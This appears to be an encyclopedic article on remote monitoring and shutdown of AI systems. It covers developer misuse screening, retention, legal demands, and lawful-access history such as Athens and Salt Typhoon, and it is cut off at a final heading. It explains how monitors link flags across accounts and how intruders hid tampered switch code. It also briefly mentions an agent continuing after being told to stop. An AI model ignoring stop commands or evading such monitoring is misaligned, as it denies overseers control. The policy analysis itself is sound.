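# Remote Monitoring and Shutdown of AI Systems: Safety Oversight and State Coercion Through the Same Channel

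## Remote access to AI systems and the older dispute over access for the state

Remote monitoring and shutdown of AI systems means watching and controlling, from a distance, AI that other people are using. A company that has built an AI model can usually read what its customers type into it, close their accounts and replace the model overnight. The cloud companies that rent out computers, and the makers of the specialised chips inside those computers, have narrower powers of the same sort. These powers can be used for safety, for example to notice that a model is helping a criminal break into a hospital's network and stop it. A state can also demand access to these powers, order companies to use them, or seize them.

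A *remote channel* is any standing technical means by which a developer, cloud company or chip maker can observe or control an AI system that it does not physically hold, or that others are using. "Standing" means that the channel exists before anybody has a particular reason to use it and remains after that reason has gone. Governments and computer scientists have argued about standing access since the early 1990s, first over telephones and then over the internet. Their dispute produced a well-developed argument that can be tested against several break-ins.

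### Four powers and three layers

The holder of a remote channel may be able to do four things: see how people use a system, identify who they are, stop the use, and change the software. In the hospital case, the developer sees the use when its screening software flags the conversation. It can identify the user from the email address and payment card in the account record, and it stops the use by closing the account. Later its engineers change the software by retraining the model, or rewriting its standing instructions, so that it refuses everybody who asks for the same thing. The power to change the software reaches furthest, because whoever has it can often add the other three.

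Who holds these powers depends on the layer. A *hosted model* runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so every request passes through those servers. The developer has all four powers over the model.

A cloud company can identify a customer and cut it off even if it cannot read the customer's data. The customer is usually another business, and what the cloud company can see depends on what that business has encrypted. In *Compute Monitoring*, a legal study of government access to cloud computing, Lu (2025) compared Amazon, Microsoft and Google. All three encrypt stored data, and Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep the keys to themselves. All three also sell a service that prevents their own staff from reading data while it is being processed. Lu found no public sign that the big providers look inside the models their customers train, but they do track how much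 computing each customer uses. They also know who is paying. A rule that the US Commerce Department drafted in 2024 would have required them to report certain large training runs by foreign customers, with each customer's name, address, means of payment, telephone numbers and internet addresses.

A chip maker, by contrast, may have no further contact with a chip after selling it. It can act on the chip remotely only through software updates and any reporting or restricting functions it has built in. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists remote enforcement through hardware as a possible policy, and includes the concentration of power and threats to privacy among the risks.

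| Layer and holder | Seeing use | Identifying users | Stopping use | Changing software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model: developer | Prompts and replies in plain text | Account, payment and login records | Refuses requests, closes accounts, withdraws models | Replaces the model or its instructions |
| Rented computers: cloud company | Amount and timing of computing; contents only if the customer has not locked them | The paying customer, seldom that customer's own users | Suspends the customer's machines | Updates the software underneath the customer's |
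| Chip: chip maker | Nothing, unless the chip reports on itself | The first buyer, perhaps not the present owner | Nothing, unless the chip has an off-switch | Issues updates, which the owner may have to install |

*Open-weight models* mostly escape this kind of remote monitoring and shutdown. Their developers have published the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so anyone can run it without the developer. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine, the developer has no log to read and no account to close, and updates arrive only if the user downloads them. No cloud company is involved either, so the only remaining means of remote control is whatever functions the chip's maker built into it. The underlying reason, according to Sastry and colleagues, is that people can copy and share a trained model as easily as any other file, while chips are physical goods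 from a handful of suppliers, who can withhold them. However, many people run open-weight models on rented machines or through a hosting company's website, which gives the hosting company roughly the same access and control the developer would have had.

### What the channel can do and who may command it

The *capability* of a remote channel, meaning what it can technically do, is easy to confuse with *authority* over it, meaning who may command it. Engineers determine capability, but authority depends on laws, contracts and ownership, and sometimes on threats or stolen passwords.

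Authority over a channel can pass from one party to another without any change to the technology. If a developer can suspend every account in a country, the command works the same way whether the developer's safety team issues it, a court orders it, a minister asks for it by phone, or an intruder sends it with an employee's password. A parliament can transfer the authority by a vote, and shareholders can transfer it by selling the company. A developer's promise to use a channel only for safety is a promise about authority, so it lasts only as long as the developer keeps that authority.

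The distinction also separates two kinds of safeguards, both of which appear in Lu's comparison of cloud companies. Amazon's contract terms bar its staff from accessing customers' content, except for disclosures required by law or a binding order. These terms limit authority, so a higher authority can override them. A key that only the customer holds limits capability, because Amazon cannot produce it even under a court order. To get around that safeguard, a state would have to go to the customer or make someone rebuild the system.

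### Signatures, signed updates and attestation

Machines controlled remotely need a way to check where their commands come from. The usual tool is the *digital signature*. A signer keeps one number secret (the private key) and publishes another (the public key). To sign a file, the signer first computes a short number from it, called a fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the file. The signer then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature. Only the holder of the private key can produce it, but anyone can check it with the public key.

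A toy version fits in a few lines. A chip maker publishes the numbers 3 and 33 and keeps the number 7 secret. Its new update has the fingerprint 4. To sign it, the maker raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature. A chip that receives the update raises 16 to the third power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This matches the fingerprint of the file that arrived, so the chip installs it. Had someone tampered with the file on the way, its fingerprint might have been 9, and the chip would have rejected it. (With numbers this small anyone could work out the secret 7. Real signatures of this type commonly replace the 33 with a number of more than six hundred digits.)

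A *signed update* is one that a machine checks in this way before installing it. *Attestation* sends a signature in the opposite direction. The chip signs a statement about itself with its own private key. A server sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint of the software it is running and sends both back. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expected. The random number prevents anyone from recording a valid answer and replaying it later.

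A valid signature proves only that somebody used the right private key. It doesn't prove that the update is good for the machine's owner or that the keyholder signed it willingly. If a ministry forced the chip maker to sign the file with fingerprint 9, the secret 7 would still produce the signature 15, the chip's sum would still come out at the expected 9, and the chip would install the update. Because nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, the keyholder is the obvious person to pressure.

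### The Clipper chip and the American wiretap law

In April 1993 the White House (1993) announced a chip, called Clipper, for small devices that people could attach to an ordinary telephone. The chip would encrypt, or scramble, their calls so that only someone with the right key could listen, but still let police tap the calls of criminals. Each device would have two unique keys, which the manufacturer would deposit when it made the device. Government agencies would need these keys to unscramble a call. This arrangement was called *key escrow*.

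*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze) describes how the Clipper chip gave the government access to encrypted calls. Each call had a temporary key. Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a block of data containing a copy of that key, encrypted with a device key that the government held. An agency that recorded the call could get the device key, decrypt the block to recover the temporary key, and play the conversation. This access was intended for federal, state and local police with legal authority to listen, but the system never spread far enough for anyone to make much use of it. Industry and some allied governments objected, and the US government abandoned key escrow in 2000, according to *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015).

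Congress did enact a narrower demand in 1994, in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) explains that the act requires telephone carriers to be able to intercept a given subscriber's communications, supply the data that identify each call, and deliver both to the government. They must do so unobtrusively and without exposing anyone else's calls. The act does not let police dictate the design of the equipment. In 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. The intended user is again an official with a lawful order, but under CALEA the carrier operates the equipment, so CALEA resembles today's hosted AI more closely than Clipper did.

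### The Athens wiretaps

The clearest case of unauthorized people using lawful-access equipment comes from Greece. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007) reconstructed it in *The Athens Affair* from parliamentary testimony and technical records. Vodafone Greece ran its mobile network on switches from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. The switch software could copy a call and send the copy to a police line. A separate program, which Ericsson sold as an option, recorded the requests that operators entered under court orders. An auditor could compare those requests with the taps running in the switch, and a tap with no matching request meant that someone was listening without permission.

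An upgrade in early 2003 gave Vodafone the tapping software, although the company had not bought the second program. Vodafone therefore had the capability to tap calls but no working record of authorizations to check taps against. The Greek decree setting out procedures for lawful interception took effect only in March 2005.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, unknown people installed rogue software in three of the network's exchanges, and in a fourth in October. It altered 29 blocks of the switches' code, started taps directly and hid its list of numbers in memory that the switch's other software had no record of. It copied calls from about 100 phones to the intruders' handsets. The tapped phones belonged to the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the US embassy, among others. Technicians normally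 verify code before they patch it, using checksums, a simple kind of fingerprint. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had altered the command that printed the checksums. Attestation tries to prevent such tampering by having protected hardware take the fingerprint, out of reach of the software under inspection.

The scheme was discovered because the intruders updated their software in January 2005 and the update blocked some text messages, which triggered a failure report. Vodafone removed the code in March, which probably alerted the intruders. The equipment was intended for Greek police officers with warrants, but Prevelakis and Spinellis could not establish who had actually used it.

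### The argument of *Keys under doormats*

By 2015 the demand for access had come back. The FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, both wanted companies to guarantee that police with a warrant could read encrypted messages. Abelson and colleagues called this "exceptional access", and their case against it runs roughly as follows:

1. Good security practice deletes keys straight after use, so that a thief who gets in today cannot read last year's messages. Exceptional access requires somebody to keep a way of reading them.
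2. Every added feature can interact badly with the others. An access feature would have to work across hundreds of thousands of developers' products, and because police would use it in secret, outsiders could hardly test it.
3. Somebody has to hold the credentials that unlock the data, and whoever steals them gets everything they open. Engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, but police want access too quickly for that.
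4. Therefore a general requirement of exceptional access would open serious holes for criminals and foreign spies, and legislators should reject it unless someone produces a concrete design that answers these problems.

They also could see no workable rule for deciding which governments qualify for a key. If the US government gets one, the British and Chinese governments will ask for one too.

The conclusion is an engineering judgement, so a better design remains possible, though the paper plainly treats one as unlikely. The paper does not object to lawful surveillance orders as such. Its evidence is mostly past cases, namely Athens and tests by the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, which found security problems in every telephone switch submitted to it that was built to comply with wiretap rules. Athens fits the second premise best, since the intruders exploited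 the switch's complexity and used the access feature itself for their own purposes.

### Salt Typhoon

Nine years later the argument seemed to be proved right, because a foreign intelligence operation had got into equipment that existed for American investigators. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) recounts how Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials tie to the Chinese state, broke into at least nine large American telecommunications companies, including Verizon and AT&T. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, got into the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some of the information that American police had requested under court orders.

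The Salt Typhoon hackers do not appear to have generally entered through the wiretap systems built for police, though people often say they did. A senior FBI official quoted in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) said that the intruders had reached these CALEA systems but had not necessarily started there. At two victims, they were already elsewhere in the network and moved across. The FCC attributes the break-ins to publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Salt Typhoon is therefore good evidence for the third premise, that access systems are worth stealing, but rather weak evidence that intruders get in through them.

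In January 2025, after the Salt Typhoon hack, the FCC ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November, calling it unlawful and ineffective and pointing to improvements that carriers had agreed to make. A letter of protest published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) cited US officials as saying that the hack had let China locate millions of people. In September 2026, two senators introduced a bill that would create voluntary cybersecurity standards (The Record, *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*). American law thus requires carriers to keep the wiretap capability but leaves much of the security around it voluntary.

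The state's own surveillance systems are vulnerable too. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating a breach of the network it uses to manage wiretaps, and later classed it as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The system held surveillance data and personal details of people under investigation. The Justice Department did not name a suspect in its notice to Congress.

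### The case for lawful access

Police reply that they have solved serious crimes through lawful access, and that a security argument that omits this is one-sided. Comey said the FBI wanted "the front door, with clarity and transparency", meaning court orders and published rules. He also argued that companies will get legal demands anyway, so an interception method planned at the design stage should be safer than one improvised after a demand arrives.

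Real prosecutions support the claim. Lu discusses a line of American cases that began when an online company found images of child sexual abuse on its own service and reported them, as federal law requires once a company knows of such images. It is less clear how far such cases support built-in access. Comey's statement, as Abelson and colleagues quote it, includes no count of crimes that went unsolved because investigators lacked that access. Abelson and colleagues answer him with a 1992 forecast, in which an FBI unit warned that within three years encryption and other changes would leave at most 40 per cent of wiretaps intelligible, and perhaps none. Key escrow failed, and investigators ended up with far more data than before. That record weakens the prediction of disaster, but it does little for the victims in the particular cases where the only evidence was a message investigators could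 not read. On these cases, the two sides mostly fail to address each other's arguments.

### Where the analogy with AI holds and where it fails

A user's messages to a hosted AI model are encrypted on the way to the developer's servers, but the servers must decrypt them for the model to answer. The operator therefore already has the plain text, and a state often has no encryption to break. The first premise of *Keys under doormats* largely does not apply here. A state can obtain a conversation the developer has kept with a legal order that the company will obey, without needing a Clipper chip.

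The two kinds of access also differ in purpose. Clipper's deposited keys served the state and did nothing for the person making the call, so its opponents could simply argue against building it. Developers of AI models built their access to run the service and catch misuse. Removing it would reduce safety, and anyone who proposes doing so has to argue that the loss is justified.

A third difference is that the holder of a remote channel to an AI system may be able to stop the system or change how it behaves, whereas a wiretap only lets someone listen. Neither Clipper nor CALEA gave anyone a way to switch off a telephone network or alter what people heard over it. Misuse of these powers also differs in how easily people can detect it. The Athens taps ran for seven months before anybody noticed, while a shutdown is obvious within minutes to everyone it affects. A quietly altered model might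 be harder to detect than a wiretap or a shutdown.

The third premise, however, applies to AI systems almost unchanged. Abelson and colleagues said explicitly that their analysis covered systems holding plain text, and they cited Chinese hackers who broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which Chinese agents the United States was watching. A developer's file of flagged conversations, or its list of users a government has asked about, would be worth stealing for the same reason. The problem of borders also applies, because a hosted model has users under many governments at once.

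The older dispute is a closer match for controls placed further from the developer and nearer the chip. If a cloud customer holds its own keys, a rule demanding the contents of its training data could force the provider to write decryption tools, and Lu argues that this would reopen the fight over encryption backdoors. She would let governments require objective figures, such as how much computing a customer used and for how long. Clipper was a chip with a built-in function for the state, and the old objections about complexity, stolen keys and rival governments apply almost unchanged to proposals to put reporting or off-switches into AI chips. The encryption dispute could also extend to hosted models again if developers start to process conversations inside sealed hardware, where they cannot read them.

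## How developers watch the use of their models

Requests to a hosted model reach the developer's servers in plain text, so the developer can check them for misuse. *Developer-side monitoring* is the developer's screening, logging and review of how people use its models. It happens in stages, and each stage can create a record about the user. A state can demand only records that exist, so what it can obtain depends on what the developer records, who can read those records and when the developer deletes them.

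Suppose that an intruder with a stolen company login asks a model for help getting into a hospital's patient database.

### Screening the request and the account

Before the model answers, a *classifier* scores the request. A classifier is a program trained to sort material into categories, such as "harmless" and "hacking". OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and blocklists used to find child sexual abuse material.

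If the score is high, the developer can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model. Anthropic does both with Claude Fable 5, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and advanced AI development, among other subjects. Depending on the settings, the system refuses such a request or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user about the switch.

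Developers also screen models' replies. Google's *Additional usage policies* cover the Gemini API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Google's models. The policies let authorised employees examine any prompt or reply that the filters flag.

The record at this stage consists of the text and the classifier's score. OpenAI puts both into what it calls abuse monitoring logs, which it generates by default for everything that passes through its own API. The score is new information about the user, because before the classifier ran, nobody had recorded that they might be a hacker.

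One high score is weak evidence, so developers also look at the account's other activity. Google may send a project for manual review if it "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". In a newer system for business customers, Anthropic looks for signs that somebody has stolen a customer's login. In the hospital case, one sign might be that someone using an accountant's login has started asking about database break-ins at three in the morning. To notice that change, the developer needs a record of what the accountant normally does.

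### Why detection needs linked histories

Later, software searches the stored conversations for patterns across sessions and accounts. Asking which software a hospital uses is ordinary, and so is asking about a published flaw in that software, but someone who asks both in one week may be preparing an attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI gave this reason for examining related requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives other examples, including users who send hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden request, and espionage or extortion campaigns that show up only across many requests. The most sophisticated misuse also involves several accounts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, so checking each exchange and then deleting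 it is not enough.

Developers can detect attackers more reliably when they can link conversations from the same user. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless conversations and catches only one in five of an attacker's, because most of them look innocent. Over twenty conversations, an honest customer has about a 2 per cent chance of getting at least one flag and roughly a one-in-a-million chance of getting three or more. An attacker gets three or more about four times in five. A threshold of three flags therefore separates the two very well, but only if the developer can tell that the twenty conversations belong together. If the attacker used a separate account for each conversation and nothing connected the accounts, each would show at most one flag, like thousands of harmless accounts.

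The calculation holds only if one false flag doesn't make the next more likely. Security researchers would reach three flags quickly, because their work regularly involves asking alarming questions.

Linking conversations therefore gives developers a reason to keep them for longer, along with evidence that two accounts belong to one person. It is harder to say how much linking adds in practice. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced systems for this kind of analysis, neither said how many attacks single-conversation checks had missed.

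### Human review

At OpenAI, trained staff then assess what the software has flagged. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says they look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can find a violation, pass the case on for closer review or dismiss it.

Reviewers will probably dismiss many of the flags. On a service with ten million harmless conversations and a hundred by attackers, the imaginary classifier above would flag ten thousand of the harmless ones and twenty of the attackers'. Reviewers would then read about five hundred harmless conversations for each one by an attacker. Human review protects innocent users from an automatic ban, but it also means that a stranger reads what they wrote.

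The companies limit who can read users' conversations. Anthropic says that, by default, none of its employees can read the conversations it retains from business users of its strongest models. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after a flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Google's reviewers for the Gemini API use an internal platform to confirm or correct the classifier's result. This adds a human judgement to the record, which a court or a police force would presumably take more seriously than a score.

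### Warnings, bans and referrals

Google may email a Gemini API customer to ask about their use, then limit access, suspend it, and as a last resort close the account, including access to other Google services. When OpenAI's reviewers find an offence that merits a ban, the company aims to cut the user off immediately, close the same person's other accounts and stop them from opening new ones. To do this, it presumably keeps some identifying details of people it has banned. Users can appeal.

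Developers refer a few cases to the police. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* describes an earlier OpenAI policy that allowed referral when reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", but excluded self-harm out of respect for users' privacy. The April 2026 policy uses the phrase "imminent and credible risk" to others, and reviewers are supposed to apply the criteria flexibly because someone planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the means and the time. This flexibility makes it easier to catch a real attacker but leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. A mistaken referral puts an innocent person's conversation in a police file, where the developer's deletion schedule no longer applies.

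### How long the records last

Data retention periods vary widely between services. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers Claude's consumer plans, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers the Gemini app. Google has separate rules for businesses that rent models through Google Cloud, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or reviewed conversations |
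|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer plans (Anthropic) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 |
| Claude, strongest models for business (Anthropic) | 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption | Longer than 30 days |
| OpenAI's own API (OpenAI) | Abuse logs up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect others from harm |
| Gemini app (Google) | 18 months by default, 72 hours if the user turns activity-saving off | Up to 3 years once a human has reviewed them |
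| Gemini API (Google) | 55 days | No separate period |
| Google Cloud, most of Google's models (Google) | No abuse log | Prompts up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, newest Anthropic and OpenAI models (Google) | Up to 30 days | No separate period |

Where retention periods differ, developers keep suspicious conversations longest, and those are the ones police are most likely to want. Anthropic applies the same limits, two years for the text and seven for the classifier's score, to flagged chats in commercial products that save conversations. Between the second year and the seventh, the company may therefore hold a score without the text that produced it. Nobody could then check whether the classifier was right, and the user would have no evidence to cite in response.

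Users have limited control over this monitoring. If they turn off activity-saving in the Gemini app, Google stops using their future chats to train its models unless they send feedback. It still uses the chats "to help protect Google, our users and the public", which may involve human reviewers.

Businesses have stronger protections, but monitoring can weaken those too. Google Cloud customers can encrypt much of their data with keys they manage themselves, which limits what Google can do with it. But Google does not use those keys to encrypt its abuse monitoring logs, which hold suspicious prompts.

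A court can also override a retention period. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that, during a lawsuit brought by the newspaper, a court ordered the company to keep consumer ChatGPT and API content indefinitely, and that this obligation ended on 26 September 2025. The order did not affect API customers whose data OpenAI had agreed not to keep, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

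### The dispute over zero retention

This kind of agreement is called *zero data retention*. OpenAI grants it to business customers case by case and makes them responsible for their own users' conduct. Even then, if a scan suggests that an image shows child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, because US law requires the company to report such material. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then keep what its classifiers flag and have people read it.

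Zero retention makes it harder for a developer to link a customer's exchanges into a history. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended zero retention for its strongest models, the "Mythos class", and began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days, including for customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models, and that Microsoft restricted their use by its own staff.

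In August OpenAI began testing an alternative with early customers, Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic announced its own, to be released gradually from the autumn, and gave eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. In both designs, conversations can stay in the customer's cloud account while the developer's software searches them for patterns.

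The designs differ in who learns the result. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company receives the category and severity of an alert without the text, and can decide on that basis whether to act. The customer sees the full alert and can send OpenAI the conversation to appeal. Anthropic sends the flags straight to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. That should work well against an intruder who has stolen a bank's login, but it would work badly if the customer were the culprit, which may be one reason the scheme is open only to eligible customers.

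If one of these designs keeps the text from the developer, a state has to order the customer to hand it over instead. But the developer still supplies the detection software, so a government that wanted to search for something other than hackers would have reason to press the developer to change it. Willing adds that buyers should ask whether "zero retention" also covers metadata and safety signals.

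Members of the public do not have this choice. The Next Web notes that zero retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, and the new scheme does not change them. A dissident is more likely to use one of these plans than a ChatGPT account held by a bank.

### What agents add to the record

An *agent* is a model that carries out tasks by itself, often with access to a person's email, files or web browser. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a warning from Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, that agents may reach private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login details. He also warns that users may not realise how much access they have given.

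According to its notice for the Gemini app, Google may collect call and message logs, contacts, screen contents and the model's reasoning steps, depending on the features in use. It may also collect cookies that contain the user's logins to other websites. Some of this information concerns people who have never used the app. If a user asks Gemini to summarise a friend's email, Google also processes the friend's words. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) lists files, credentials, payment information and "AI agents that act on their behalf" among the things people entrust to the company.

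Developers have a safety reason to record what agents do, since an agent can go wrong even when the user means no harm. For instance, it may carry on after the user has told it to stop, which OpenAI gives as an example of a risk that develops over the course of a task. An investigator would need the sequence of actions, which may include the emails the agent opened and the pages it visited.

A developer does not necessarily keep a record of everything its model can access. As O'Shaughnessy pointed out, a government can get only what the company has collected and kept in a form that can be linked to a user. If an agent reads a thousand emails and keeps none of them, its developer has much less to hand over than one that logs every screen.

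### What monitoring has caught

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked for help planning an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user had also asked the model to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations against opponents inside and outside China. OpenAI inferred from this that the Chinese police were putting considerable resources into a long-running campaign to silence critics.

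The model refused to help with one campaign. OpenAI learned about the others because it could read the reports the user had put into the chat. Monitoring exposed state coercion in this case, but it could also serve that coercion, because a developer can recognise a protest organiser from her leaflets in the same way that it can recognise a police officer from his reports.

In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026). Their operators were using ChatGPT to debug a tool that searched social media for human rights demonstrations, so that they could pass the findings to the Chinese authorities. Hussain also tested how far refusals alone would stop such work. Between March and May 2026, ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 surveillance tasks requested in plain language. The tasks were not a representative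 sample, and some could pass as ordinary technical work, but the result suggests that a developer relying on refusals would miss many surveillance requests.

Since 2024 OpenAI has also reported banning accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. In August 2024 it closed the accounts of an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments on subjects such as the US presidential election. Most of the social media posts OpenAI found had drawn few or no reactions. Campaigns like this publish their work outside ChatGPT, so OpenAI can see only part of them in its chat logs.

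OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and its reports would not include a campaign that the company missed. The reports are therefore better evidence that monitoring can work than of how often it does.

### The objection to human readers

People tell chatbots things they might not type into a search engine, and many don't expect another person to read them. In September 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI pays hundreds of outside contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the codename Project Lily. According to Constantin's *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, with hints about past conversations and where in the world the person lives.

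The same month, two users filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that the company misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

OpenAI says it removes personal information before the contractors see anything. It concedes that some sensitive details may remain, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026). In its description of the filter, OpenAI also warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. The company did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, but it pointed to a help page after the article was published. Anthropic told 404 Media that it uses human reviewers only for users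 who have switched the setting on, and that it removes account identifiers first. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

In Europe, removing names from data may not exempt a company from its duty to inform the people the data describes. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that this duty applies when the company collects the data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify those people.

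Project Lily exists to improve the model's answers, so OpenAI could end it and still detect misuse. The lawsuit is therefore a weaker argument against safety monitoring than it may appear. But the companies' best answer to the complaint, that contractors can rate replies without knowing who asked the questions, is harder to give for safety review. A reviewer who finds somebody planning a murder must be able to trace the account, close it and perhaps give the police a name.

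## How states obtain user records from AI developers

Governments ask AI developers for account details more often than for conversations. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, in the first half of 2026 they sent the company 620 requests for *non-content data*, such as names, email addresses and payment records, and 146 for *content data*, the messages between users and the model. American law protects content more strongly, so police need a different legal document for each.

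Most state requests for user records are a form of *compelled access*, which covers any disclosure, help or action that a state obtains from a company by legal order or threat.

### The legal instruments

Suppose a detective investigating the hospital break-in has a suspect's email address. She can get the name and payment details on the matching account with a *subpoena*, a written demand that usually needs no judge's approval. She needs a *search warrant* to read the conversations. To get one, she must describe exactly what she wants and persuade a judge that there is probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the account holds evidence of a crime. OpenAI's published policy for government agencies (2026) follows this division.

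The warrant may take weeks, and by then the developer may have deleted the text on its normal schedule. The detective can first send a *preservation request*, which no judge has to approve. OpenAI then keeps the data for 90 days, and for another 90 if she asks again, but she still needs the warrant to read it. If the company would have deleted a conversation on 31 March, a request that arrives on 20 March preserves it until mid-June.

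Police who think someone is about to die can send an *emergency request* for user records without court papers. They have to explain why there is no time to get the papers, and the company decides whether to comply.

For national security purposes, the FBI can also issue a *national security letter* without a judge's approval, but only for limited information about a user's identity. The government can use orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to demand content as well, and a special court that meets in secret supervises these orders.

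| Instrument | Who approves it | What it yields | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually a prosecutor or agency | Account details | Company tells the user unless the law or a court forbids it |
| Search warrant | Judge | Conversations and files | Same |
| Preservation request | The agency itself | Nothing yet; the company keeps a copy | OpenAI says only that it may tell the user |
| Emergency request | The company | Whatever it thinks will prevent death or serious injury | Company may stay silent if telling the user is dangerous |
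| National security letter | FBI | Limited identity details | FBI can forbid the company to mention it |
| FISA order | Secret court | Conversations and account details | Company may publish only a broad range of numbers |

The secrecy rules affect whether anyone contests a demand. The user has the most reason to object but cannot stop a warrant they learn of only after the company has complied. OpenAI promises to notify users once a gag order expires. Until then, the developer is the only party outside the government that can object, and it has to spend its own money defending a customer who may well be a criminal.

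### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

Investigators used the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, unsealed in October 2025, to seek the identity of a user whose prompts they already had. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, by the surveillance scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, describes the case. An undercover federal agent from Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted images of child sexual abuse. The administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the replies. The government copied two of these exchanges into its warrant application and asked OpenAI for the account behind them, including the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents remain secret. The government has since arrested a suspect.

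In a *reverse prompt search*, the government gives a company a known prompt and demands to know who typed it. To answer, the company has to look through the records of people whom nobody suspects. By contrast, when the FBI served a warrant on Elon Musk's company xAI for a suspect's conversations with the Grok chatbot, it already knew whose account it wanted, so xAI could go straight to that account.

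Pfefferkorn considers the ChatGPT warrant properly limited because the two exchanges were so distinctive that they were very unlikely to match anyone else. More ordinary prompts would match many people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If one in a million of them asked how to stay safe at a protest, a demand for everyone who had asked would produce 800 names and might also produce their other conversations. Abdalla notes that people's exchanges with AI tend to be long, which makes them more revealing than a list of search terms.

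OpenAI's policy may block the broader kind of demand, since it requires enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The company evidently thought that two distinctive exchanges met this standard. It has not said how it would handle a prompt that matched 800 accounts. Pfefferkorn points out in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that a developer that can find one account from a prompt can presumably list several.

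Safety monitoring could make such searches more powerful. Police who ask a search engine for everyone who typed a phrase have to guess the phrase, but an AI developer's classifiers can recognise a subject however the user words it. An agency might therefore ask the developer for everyone who discussed organising a strike.

Google's experience suggests that this sort of demand can spread quickly. In 2016 it received its first *geofence warrant*, a warrant for data on every phone near a given place at a given time. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

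### The published figures

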